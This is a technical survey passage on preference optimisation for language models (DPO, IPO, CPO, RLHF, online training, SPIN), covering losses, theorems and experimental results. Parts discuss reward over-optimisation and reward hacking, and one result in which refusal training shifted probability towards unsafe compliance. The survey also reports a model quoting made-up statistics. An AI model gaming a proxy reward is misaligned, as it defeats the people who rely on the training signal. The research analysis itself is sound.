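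Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

(gap − 1/(2τ))².

Here τ sets the strength of the regularisation, as β does in DPO. With τ = 0.1 the target gap is 5, so the loss pushes a gap of 8 back towards 5. If people disagree about a pair and the dataset includes both orders in proportion to their preferences, the best gap is (2p − 1)/(2τ), where p is the fraction of people who prefer the first response.

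| Share preferring the chosen answer | Best gap under DPO, β = 0.1 | Best gap under IPO, τ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Infinite | 5 |

IPO's settings are easy to misread because papers write its loss differently. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* writes it as (β × gap − 1)², so the target for the gap is 10 at β = 0.1. The version written with τ has the same target when τ is half of β.

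A finite target limits how far apart training can push the two answers in a pair, but it does not constrain answers outside the pairs. In the example with conflicting labels, IPO's loss, like DPO's, does not depend on the probability of the third answer.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The DPO loss can improve while both answers become less likely, because it depends only on the gap between their log-probabilities, measured relative to the reference model. The rejected answer's probability just has to fall by a larger factor than the chosen one's. Suppose each answer starts at 0.30, and training takes the chosen one to 0.10 and the rejected one to 0.001. The gap rises from 0 to 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. The total probability of all other answers rises from 0.40 to 0.90, although no annotator compared them.

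Researchers use the term "likelihood displacement" for this fall in the chosen answer's probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) traces it to pairs whose two answers are similar. When the model represents two answers in nearly the same way, an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Suppose both answers to an unsafe prompt are refusals, and annotators preferred the politer one. Making the blunt refusal less likely can make refusals in general less likely, and answers that comply may then become more likely.

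In the paper's experiments on training a model to refuse unsafe prompts, probability similarly moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning, and the training made the model less safe. The paper derives a score, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES), that uses the model's internal representations of the two answers to find the pairs responsible. Removing pairs with a high CHES score, after adjusting for length, prevented the loss of safety. Developers can therefore address the problem at least partly by leaving out pairs whose answers are too alike.

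The probability of the chosen answers can fall even as the policy improves. Developers often run SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, so those answers are roughly what the reference model would produce. Their average log-ratio then estimates −KL(reference || policy), the negative of the forward KL. A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can only fall as the policy moves away from the reference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* plots win rates against the square root of the forward KL, estimated this way on held-out data. Win rates first rise as the chosen answers become less likely, and then decline.

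Whether displacement is harmful depends on where the probability goes, which the loss and the log-probabilities of the pairs don't show. The same paper includes a small experiment that does show this, because its tasks are simple enough to track every possible sequence. A recurrent network, which picked one of three actions at each step of a short tree, was trained on three demonstrations and then on a single preference pair. DPO, IPO and a third loss, SLiC, all moved a substantial share of probability onto sequences that appeared in neither the demonstrations nor the pair, at β values of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5. Repeated DPO runs with the same settings gave noticeably different results, as expected if many policies fit the data equally well. One preference pair is an extreme case, but real preference datasets are also very small compared with the number of possible answers.

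### Over-optimisation without a reward model

The main experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested whether quality would rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues had found in RLHF. Rafailov and colleagues used 92,000 preference pairs over summaries of Reddit posts to train Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size with DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. SLiC uses a hinge loss, which is zero once β times the gap exceeds 1. GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out prompts, and Rafailov and colleagues used the win rate in place of a gold reward.

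With all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence up to a point and then fell. When a small β allowed a large KL, models usually did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse while the KL kept growing. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its reference and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion-parameter model deteriorated less. At the same nominal β, IPO reached lower KL values than DPO and was less prone to this decline, showing little or none at the largest size. This fits Azar and colleagues' argument about finite targets.

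With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the position of any single peak is uncertain. The general pattern is more certain, because it recurred across model sizes and losses, and also appeared when DPO and SLiC were used with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on a different dataset. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fitted about as well as the formula.

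Length explains only part of the decline. Adding a length penalty to DPO changed the win rate at each KL but did not prevent over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. Length also accounted for more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference. A tight KL limit may therefore lead a policy to change mainly in simple features such as length.

Dai and colleagues, whose method penalises tokens that are unfamiliar to the reward model, appear to contradict these results. They argue that DPO avoids reward over-optimisation because it doesn't use a reward model to score new answers. In their tests, DPO beat the initial 7-billion-parameter model in 66% of comparisons and a badly over-optimised PPO model in 62%, but won only 26% against their own method. They accept that DPO can be over-optimised in another sense, by overfitting to the training pairs.

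Much of the disagreement is about what "reward over-optimisation" means. Dai and colleagues use it for a specific mechanism, in which reinforcement learning finds unfamiliar answers that a reward model wrongly scores highly. DPO does no such search, so they are right by that definition. Rafailov and colleagues use the term for a pattern in the results, in which quality falls as the policy moves further from its reference. They concede that reward hacking is not well defined for methods like DPO. The two sets of results are compatible, because a final win rate against PPO cannot show whether DPO's quality had already peaked and begun to fall.

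However, overfitting does not seem to fully explain DPO's decline. The win rate often fell within the first epoch, before the model had seen any pair twice. Rafailov and colleagues also compared checkpoints by how well the implicit reward ranked the answers in preference pairs. Within each model size, neither better ranking nor a lower loss was associated with better summaries. A policy can score well on the pairs and still put its probability on poor answers that the pairs do not include. Dai and colleagues themselves list a bias towards unfamiliar answers among DPO's weaknesses. DPO avoids querying a reward model on such answers, but it cannot detect when the policy begins to produce them.

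### When the reference prefers the rejected answer

Yang and colleagues challenge the claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective. For a given pair, let δ be the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one under some policy, and let Δr be their difference in true reward. The closed form then gives

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β,

where δ* belongs to the best RLHF policy and δ_ref to the reference. According to their theorem, DPO and RLHF are equivalent if and only if δ_ref > −Δr/β for every pair in the data. In other words, the best RLHF policy must favour the answer that people prefer. The condition fails when the reference leans so strongly towards the rejected answer that the reward cannot make up the difference.

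For example, suppose the reference gives the chosen answer a probability of 2% and the rejected one 60%, with Δr = 1 and β = 0.5. Then δ_ref is −3.4, the reward term Δr/β adds 2, and δ* is −1.4. Under the best RLHF policy, the rejected answer is still about four times as likely as the chosen one. A DPO policy that reached the same point would look successful on a training curve, because its loss would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.31.

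The example shows a real danger, but the theorem seems to misidentify when DPO and RLHF differ. To prove that they differ when the condition fails, Yang and colleagues shift the best RLHF policy slightly towards the chosen answer and show that the DPO loss falls. But with only one label per pair, the DPO loss always falls as the gap grows, so the same shift also lowers it when the condition holds. If the data instead contain both orders in the proportions that Bradley-Terry predicts for Δr = 1 (73% and 27%), the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of exactly 2. This is also the RLHF optimum, and both methods favour the rejected answer by 4 to 1. The condition identifies pairs on which that shared optimum goes against human preference. DPO and RLHF differ because of one-sided labels, as Azar and colleagues had already argued.

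Their argument about gradients is stronger. If δ_ref is −50 and β = 0.1, the policy's log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers must rise by 50 before it favours the chosen one. By then the σ factor in the gradient has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.007. Training can easily end before that point, with a much lower loss but a policy that still favours the rejected answer.

To see how common such pairs are, Yang and colleagues checked a preference dataset against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1. The condition failed for 45.5% of pairs. The average Δr/β was only 0.20, while δ_ref had a standard deviation of 46.69, so the check in effect tested whether the reference gave the chosen answer a lower total probability. Longer answers usually have lower total probabilities, so many of the failures may be due only to length. The scale of the rewards is also doubtful. An average Δr/β of 0.20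 means an average Δr of 0.02, and under Bradley-Terry people would then prefer the chosen answer only 50.5% of the time. For a 90% preference, Δr/β would be 22. That is still less than half the standard deviation of δ_ref, so the condition would probably fail for many pairs even with better-scaled rewards.

Their remedy, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a higher δ on the preference pairs. The resulting loss is

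−log σ(β × gap − γ [1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x)]).

The subtracted margin keeps the gradient large for longer, particularly when the answers have low probability under the reference model. Setting γ to zero recovers DPO. With a large enough γ, the best policy favours the chosen answer in every pair. The formula cannot apply literally to long answers, because an answer with a log-probability of −100 would have a margin of around 10⁴³, and updates on it would never shrink. The experiments use γ = 0.25, so the probabilities are presumably rescaled, for example by averaging per token.

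A second version imposes a hard constraint instead. If the reference ranks a pair badly wrong, it cancels out of the loss, which then compares δ with a fixed positive margin. The loss is almost the same as ordinary DPO for pairs that the reference ranks firmly the right way. Yang and colleagues analyse this version mathematically but leave testing it to future work.

CPO was tested on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against several other methods, including SimPO, which drops the reference model and scores answers by their average log-probability per token.

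| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

CPO's lead over DPO on AlpacaEval 2 is too small to mean much. On Arena-Hard, the two methods' 90% confidence intervals do not overlap, but the gap between them is small. The value of γ used throughout was the best of seven that Yang and colleagues tried on AlpacaEval 2, which may slightly inflate CPO's scores. IPO scored well below DPO, so its resistance to over-optimisation in the summarisation experiments did not lead to better scores here.

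Yang and colleagues tested the theory more directly by deliberately making the reference worse. They fine-tuned the model on the rejected answers from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO's length-controlled win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, and CPO's were 27.6%, 27.3% and 24.3%. The gaps between the two methods are much larger than in the main comparison, which supports the idea that DPO struggles to correct a reference that favours the rejected answers. CPO also did worse than the 34.0% it scored under the same judge when it started from the original model, although some of that drop may come from having fewer pairs to train on. When DPO started from the original model and every negative δ_ref in its loss was raised to zero, it reached only 23.9%.

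## RLHF and DPO compared on the same preference data

Given the same preference pairs, RLHF and DPO start with the same information about what people want. RLHF trains its reward model on those pairs, and training a policy against that model adds no human judgements. If RLHF still produces a better policy, it must make better use of the pairs.

Three differences could explain such an advantage for RLHF over DPO: RLHF has a separate reward model, it trains on fresh answers from the current policy, and its KL penalty applies to those answers. Researchers often conflate these differences because PPO has all three features and DPO has none. DPO variants with some of these features help separate their effects.

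| Method | Separate reward model | Answers used in training | Answers on which the KL penalty acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | No | Fixed dataset | Fixed dataset |
| Iterated DPO | Usually, to label new pairs | Generated at the start of each round | The same answers |
| Online DPO or IPO | Usually, to label new pairs | Generated by the current policy | The same answers |
| PPO | Yes | Generated by the current policy | The same answers |

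Training is online if the current policy generates the answers, and offline if they come from a fixed dataset.

### With unlimited comparisons

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) first assumes infinitely many comparisons and perfect optimisation. It scores a policy by its average true reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Under these assumptions, a method can fall short only if the reward model cannot represent the true reward or the language model cannot represent the best policy.

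| Reward model adequate? | Policy adequate? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Both methods reach the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, and sometimes better |
| No | Yes | DPO reaches the best policy, and RLHF may not |
| No | No | Either method can win |

If the reward model can represent the true reward but the language model can't represent the optimal policy, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best available policy. DPO finds the available policy whose implicit reward best fits the comparisons, which may not be the best one. For example, suppose answers A, B and C have true rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the reference gives them probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and β is 1. The language model can represent only two policies: the reference, and one with probabilities of 0.585, 0.215 and 0.20. The second policy has the right odds between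 A and B but produces the bad answer C a fifth of the time. If the compared answers come from the reference, C rarely appears, so the second policy has the lower DPO loss (0.66 against 0.69). RLHF would keep the reference, which scores 0.49 on the true objective, while the second policy scores −0.13.

Fresh samples would expose the mistake in this example, because the second policy often produces C. But Shi and colleagues construct a case in which fresh samples do not help, and online DPO ends with the same inferior policy as ordinary DPO.

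If only the reward model is too limited, the advantage shifts to DPO, which can fit the preferences directly while RLHF optimises a wrong reward. If the reward model and the policy are both too limited, the result depends on whether the reward model or DPO's implicit reward is closer to the truth. The two methods tie if the reward model and the implicit reward can represent exactly the same functions. Online DPO can then beat both, but in this analysis every fresh pair is labelled using true human preferences, so it uses more human information than the fixed dataset contains.

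Shi and colleagues expect an inadequate policy to be more common than an inadequate reward model of the same size. A reward model only has to score finished answers, whereas a policy has to assign probabilities token by token. The best probability for a token depends on how good its likely continuations are, which depends on the reference model. This would explain why developers have been able to use reward models much smaller than their policies, such as a 6-billion-parameter reward model for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

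The researchers tested the cases on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, and used another model's scores as the true rewards. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and scoring layer. RLHF did better than online DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to an especially weak reward model. The results agree with the theory, but they come from three runs per setting on a small, old model.

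### With limited comparisons

Shi and colleagues' second result concerns the number of comparisons, n. They consider answers two tokens long and describe each partial answer by d features, of which only k affect the reward for the first token. The error is the squared difference between the true and learned reward gaps, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. They prove that this error can be as small as order k log d / n for RLHF's reward model. For DPO, it is at least of order d/n, however the policy is fitted, once n is at least of order d².

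DPO does worse because its implicit reward for the first token also has to reflect the value of possible second tokens. That value can depend on all d features, so DPO has to estimate about d quantities, while a reward model has to estimate only k.

If d = 1,000, k = 10 and n = 1,000,000, then, ignoring constants, d/n is 0.001 and k log d / n is 0.00007, about fourteen times smaller. Real rewards are probably less sparse. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier measurement in which a reward model fine-tuned on frozen features relied on 4.2% to 7.5% of them. With d = 1,000, those percentages would reduce the advantage to a factor of about 2 to 3.5.

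The result also relies on an impractical way of fitting the reward model. To achieve an error of order k log d / n, the estimator has to find the best set of k features, and there are about 10²³ ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the absolute size of the weights, but the proven upper bound on its error is of order √(k log d / n). In the example this bound is 0.008, eight times DPO's minimum error. Wherever n is large enough for the lower bound on DPO's error to apply, the practical estimator's upper bound is no better than d/n. Its actual error may be smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for ordinary reward-model training.

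The experiment gives more direct support. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either as a reward model or with DPO, and found that the reward model predicted preferences better than the DPO model as data became scarcer. This held for both general-quality and safety labels.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, derived earlier bounds on the estimation error in the policy's final reward, assuming that rewards are linear in d_R features and log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalisation. The bounds are of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. The table gives their values for β = 0.1, leaving out constants.

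| Comparisons | RLHF, d_R = 1,000 | RLHF, d_R = 100 | DPO, d_P = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

With equal dimensions, RLHF has the smaller error up to about d/β² comparisons, here 100,000, and DPO does beyond that. Developers can improve DPO's bound on small datasets by raising β. The best β is about √(d_P/n), which makes the error √(d_P/n), so any remaining difference between the methods comes from the dimensions of the reward and the policy. But a larger β also holds the policy closer to the reference, so both methods have another error term that grows with β. RLHF could remove that term by setting β to zero, because its estimation error does not depend on β, whereas DPO's estimation error would become infinite.

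If the reward is not linear in the chosen features, RLHF has an additional error that more data cannot remove. DPO can reduce the corresponding error by lowering β as the dataset grows. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' case of an inadequate reward model.

### Data coverage

The suggestion that RLHF could set β to zero seems to conflict with the evidence on over-optimisation. The suggestion depends on coverage, which is how well the compared answers represent the answers a policy might produce. Nika and colleagues multiply each error by a coverage number that grows when the two answers in each pair barely differ in some feature. For example, if the answers in every pair were equally long, the data would not show whether people prefer long answers, and a policy trained without a penalty could drift towards any length that the reward model overrated.

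Poor coverage affects both methods. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, prove that any policy RLHF can reach by exploiting errors in its reward model also minimises the DPO loss. Some policies that RLHF excludes also minimise the DPO loss, including ones that favour answers the reference model would never give. In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers, DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the data. PPO's reward model also overrated missing answers, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

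Fresh samples can improve coverage during training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) shows that, with large enough batches, each update produces a policy whose answers cover the target policy better, which makes the next update more accurate. It also proves a lower bound on the data needed by any offline method whose answers all come from the base model. The gap between online and offline methods can grow exponentially with the overhead from poor coverage. However, the extra pairs need labels, and if a learned reward model supplies them, its training data limit their accuracy.

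### Experiments on fixed datasets

Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, tested the effect of uneven answer quality in a dataset. They trained a 160-million-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, with PPO using a 70-million-parameter reward model. In the high-quality dataset, the chosen answer was the best of 16 samples, and the rejected one came at random from the other 15. In the mixed dataset, half the prompts instead had pairs made from two samples. A larger reward model picked the chosen answers and scored the final policies.

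Over five runs, DPO scored lower on the mixed dataset than on the high-quality one, while RLHF did about equally well on both. This is probably because a reward model can learn from a comparison between two poor answers without making the policy more likely to produce either, whereas DPO pushes the policy towards the better of the two. RLHF's overall reward was about the same as DPO's, so the experiment shows that RLHF is more robust to mixed data, but not that it produces a better final policy.

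Filtered DPO adds a reward model trained on the same preference dataset as the policy. Before each epoch, the policy answers every prompt, and the method discards a pair if the reward model scores the policy's answer higher than the chosen one. The policy does not train on these fresh answers. With a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, filtered DPO on data of mixed quality matched ordinary DPO on high-quality data. On a dataset of helpfulness comparisons, filtering raised a 2.8-billion-parameter policy's win rate against its starting model from 54% with ordinary DPO to 63%. A separate reward model can therefore improve offline training, although the filter also relies on fresh answers.

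Xu and colleagues compared PPO and DPO on larger models. On a dialogue dataset with Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, with the rest tied. The differences were larger on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. The table shows results for a Llama-2-7B model first fine-tuned on safe answers. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, an openly released model.

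| Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| DPO also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterated DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

Filtering the preference data could make DPO safer, but removing pairs of two safe answers also removed most of the evidence about which safe answers were helpful. PPO did well on both safety and helpfulness but needed careful tuning. In a separate test on programming problems, a basic version of PPO cut a 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on the easiest problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the reward signal, using larger batches and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised the rate to 44.4%. Earlier comparisons that favoured DPO may therefore have used poorly tuned PPO.

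The quality of the preference pairs can matter more than the choice between PPO and DPO. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two methods across many datasets and evaluations. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), that comparison showed an 8% improvement from better preference data and a 2.5% improvement from using PPO instead of DPO.

### Online against offline training

PPO and DPO differ in too many ways for these experiments to show which difference matters. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) therefore used the same IPO loss for online and offline training in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They trained the offline policy directly on a dataset labelled by an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model. For online training, they first trained a 770-million-parameter proxy model on that dataset, then used it to label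 new answers from a policy of the same size.

Tang and colleagues compared online and offline training at equal KL divergence from the starting model, on four datasets for summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. Both eventually over-optimised. Online training generally had higher win rates at a given KL and reached a higher peak on every dataset, even though they tuned only the offline runs extensively. The difference in peaks was small on the chat and harmlessness data.

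They then tested several explanations, including coverage. They saved every pair from an online run, with its proxy labels, and trained an offline policy on the saved pairs in random order. Offline training improved little, except on the chat data, where it came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, but performance dropped sharply as the order became more random. Training therefore needed answers from a policy close to the one being trained, not just the right collection of answers.

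Training on better answers did not bring offline policies level with online ones either. Tang and colleagues generated a new dataset with the final online policies, labelled it with the golden model, and trained an offline policy on it from the original starting point. That policy improved only slightly on the starting model. An offline policy did better when its dataset came from a model close to its starting point.

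The ability to rank answers also proved distinct from the ability to write them. On the original dataset, offline policies used as judges chose the right answer 60–70% of the time, while online policies chose it less than half the time but wrote better answers. Among the offline policies, ranking accuracy had little relation to answer quality. A gap between online and offline policies remained with a different type of loss and with larger policies, though none of these models was close to the frontier even in 2024.

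### Which difference matters most

Of the three differences, fresh samples have the clearest evidence as a cause of the gap. In the shuffled experiment, the offline policy had the same answers and proxy labels as the online one, so the gap cannot come from the reward model. *Humanline* (2025) cites earlier work on PPO that also supports this, in which an offline version with fixed data and a fixed reference model performed about as well as offline DPO.

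A separate reward model still matters, particularly when comparisons are few or the data are of mixed quality. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) found that a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model ranked 62% of pairs correctly on a mixed test set, compared with 54% for a DPO-trained model of the same size. More importantly, online training without new human labels needs a way to judge new answers, and a reward model can do this by extending a fixed set of comparisons to them. If it extends them badly, online training suffers. In Liu and colleagues' PPO experiments, policies trained with more accurate reward models scored higher.

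The effect of where the KL is measured is harder to isolate. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline methods do worse because they regularise on answers from the wrong distribution. The mathematics of IPO makes this plausible. Let L and L′ be the log-ratios of policy to reference for the two answers in a pair. IPO's squared loss contains (L − L′)². If both answers come from the current policy, and the training code treats them as fixed samples, the average gradient of this term is

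4 E[L ∇log π] = 4 ∇KL(π || π_ref).

The loss then penalises the true reverse KL. When the answers come from a fixed dataset, the penalty does not equal the reverse KL, and the policy can move towards answers outside the dataset.

But switching to fresh samples changes both which answers the policy learns preferences from and which answers the penalty applies to. Tang and colleagues' experiments do not separate these two effects. Gao and colleagues' earlier result suggests that the explicit penalty is not the main cause, since removing it from PPO left the relationship between KL and quality almost unchanged. A direct test would keep the preference data fixed and add a KL penalty computed on fresh answers, which would not need preference labels.

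### How far online DPO closes the gap

Iterated DPO improves on ordinary DPO by labelling new answers with a reward model and training on them in rounds. In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, DPO scored 0.611 on average, iterated DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718, according to a reward model kept for evaluation. Iteration closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO won 36% of comparisons against iterated DPO and lost 28%. *Humanline* likewise concludes from earlier studies that online DPO closes much of the gap with PPO but not all of it.

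*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a semi-online version of DPO, in which the model that generates answers is updated to match the policy every s training steps. Developers can choose s, and training is fully online when s = 1. Tang and colleagues found that light shuffling does no harm, which suggests that s can be somewhat larger without making the results much worse. A larger s would make generation easier to organise.

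Training on fresh samples also has limits. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that in online preference methods, if the policy almost never produces a good answer, comparing its own answers will rarely reveal one. To address this, *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) adds a term to its online method that encourages the policy to try unfamiliar answers. The paper's offline method discourages such answers, because no new labels will arrive to correct a mistake. Relying too heavily on the policy's own answers can also make training unstable, according to earlier studies cited in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025).

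Xu and colleagues' programming experiments show that DPO can make a model worse even when the preference labels are accurate. Test cases supplied the labels for iterated DPO and the rewards for PPO, so neither method depended on a learned reward model. On the easiest problems, iterated DPO lowered the 34-billion-parameter model's success rate from 38.6% to 34.2%, while PPO raised it to 44.4%. When the model produced no correct program, iterated DPO used a solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. This made those pairs partly offline, which may have contributed to the decline.

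Iterated DPO also differed from PPO in its reference model. Xu and colleagues reset it to the latest policy after each round, so from the second round on, no penalty kept the policy close to the base model. On SafeRLHF, the share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after the first round to 99.9% after the fourth, while helpfulness stayed about three points below Beaver's.

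## Self-play against human-written answers

SPIN trains a model with DPO's loss on preference pairs that no annotator has compared. In *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) began with an SFT dataset and a model already fine-tuned on it.

### One round of SPIN

A round starts from the current model, π_t, which in the first round is the base model.

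1. π_t writes one answer, y′, to every prompt.
2. The training code pairs each y′, as the rejected answer, with the dataset's answer, y, as the chosen one.
3. A copy of π_t trains on the pairs, with π_t as the reference model.

The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log [π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)] − β log [π(y′ | x)/π_t(y′ | x)]).

The trained copy, π_{t+1}, is then both the opponent and the reference in the next round. The formula is the same as DPO's, but the penalty limits only how far the model moves within each round. In the instructions that Chen and colleagues published with their code, each round from the second on also trains on the previous round's pairs, which increases the training set from 50,000 pairs to 100,000.

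Chen and colleagues derive this loss from a game. One player is a scoring function f, trained to score human answers above the opponent's answers. The opponent then chooses the policy that maximises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from π_t. This policy is proportional to π_t exp(f/β), by the same closed form that DPO uses. If f has the form β log(π/π_t), the policy is π itself. Training the scoring function therefore also produces the next opponent, so one model can play both parts.

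The theory allows other loss functions, as long as they are convex and decreasing. Chen and colleagues rejected a linear loss because it has no lower limit, so training could keep reducing it by pushing the probability of the generated answers towards zero.

### The fixed point and the size of the steps

Suppose the model's distribution already equals the dataset's, p_data. Then for any two texts a and b, either is equally likely to be the human answer in the pair. The average loss over the two orders is ½[ℓ(d) + ℓ(−d)], where ℓ is the loss and d is β times the log-ratio of a minus that of b. Because ℓ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that this average is at least ℓ(0), the loss if the policy does not change. No change to the policy can therefore lower the average loss, so p_data is a fixed point of the method.

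If the distributions differ, the logistic loss has its minimum elsewhere. The odds that a is the human answer and b the model's, and not the reverse, are p_data(a)π_t(b) to p_data(b)π_t(a). The loss is lowest when β times the gap equals the logarithm of those odds, which gives

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x) [p_data(y | x)/π_t(y | x)]^(1/β).

With β = 1, a single perfect round would reach p_data, while with other values it would undershoot or overshoot. The table uses a prompt with two possible answers, A and B. The dataset gives A 60% of the time, and the model initially gives it 50% of the time.

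| β | Probability of A after one exact round | After two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69.2% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | Almost 0 |

Each exact round multiplies the remaining error in the log-odds by 1 − 1/β. With β = 5, the error shrinks by a fifth per round. With β = 0.1, the factor is −9, so the model overshoots the target and ends up nine times as far away on the other side. The rounds may therefore not converge to a fixed point even when one exists. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later proved convergence under the assumption that β is at least 1.

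Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in every round but the last, when they raised it to 5.0. Each round trains for only two epochs at a very low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷ at first, then 10⁻⁷ for the last two rounds), so the model doesn't come near the exact optimum. As in ordinary DPO, much of the regularisation that the theory attributes to β comes from early stopping.

### The ceiling

The fixed point also limits the method, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the model can at best match the dataset. But it gives the drift a definite endpoint. Although the reference changes every round, a policy that converged to p_data would be no further from the base model than the dataset is.

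SFT has the same optimum as SPIN, because it minimises the forward KL divergence from the dataset's distribution to the model's. So SPIN can only help where SFT has not reached that optimum. SFT trains only on the dataset's answers, so it has no direct way to detect bad answers that the model gives too often. SPIN samples such answers from the model and lowers their probability.

For example, when asked how people in Southampton commute, the fine-tuned model in the 2024 experiments gave exact percentages that it had probably made up. The dataset's answer included a disclaimer that it had no current data, then named buses as the traditional choice. After one round of SPIN, the model also gave no figures. By the third round, however, its answer to a question about economic growth in Horsham began with a disclaimer about lacking recent data but then quoted growth rates to a decimal place from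 a supposed consultancy report.

The prompts and supposedly human-written answers in these experiments came from UltraChat200k, a filtered subset of dialogues generated with OpenAI's Turbo models. The 7-billion-parameter model was therefore learning to imitate a larger commercial one, and could at best match that model's quality.

### The results of 2024

Chen and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on UltraChat200k, and used 50,000 prompts from that dataset. They compared SPIN with a DPO model trained from the same starting point on about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had judged. The table gives the Open LLM Leaderboard average and the scores on three of its six tests. Rounds are numbered from one here, but from zero in the SPIN and SPACE papers.

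| Model | Average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 60.92 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 60.03 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 59.34 |
| SPIN, round 3 | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 59.93 |
| SPIN, round 4 | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | 59.99 |
| DPO on GPT-4's judgements | 61.31 | 33.43 | 55.19 | 58.52 |
| SPIN, round 4, then DPO | 64.05 | 37.98 | 60.07 | 59.68 |

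SPIN overtook DPO in the second round without any new labels. Another epoch of SFT lowered the starting model's average score to 57.23. Training for more epochs on the first round's pairs did not match the second round's results, so fresh answers from the updated model mattered. SPIN's MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over three rounds.

More than three-quarters of the total gain came from GSM8K and TruthfulQA, while MMLU fell slightly. The leaderboard is also a poor test of DPO, because it measures knowledge and reasoning, whereas DPO used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better. DPO still added almost a point after four rounds of SPIN, most of it on TruthfulQA and Winogrande, so the preference pairs contained information that the SFT data did not.

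These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the model dates from 2023 and exact replication is difficult. Chen and colleagues replaced incorrect datasets on their download page in April 2024, and they warn that scores change with the version of the evaluation software.

### Scores that peak and then fall

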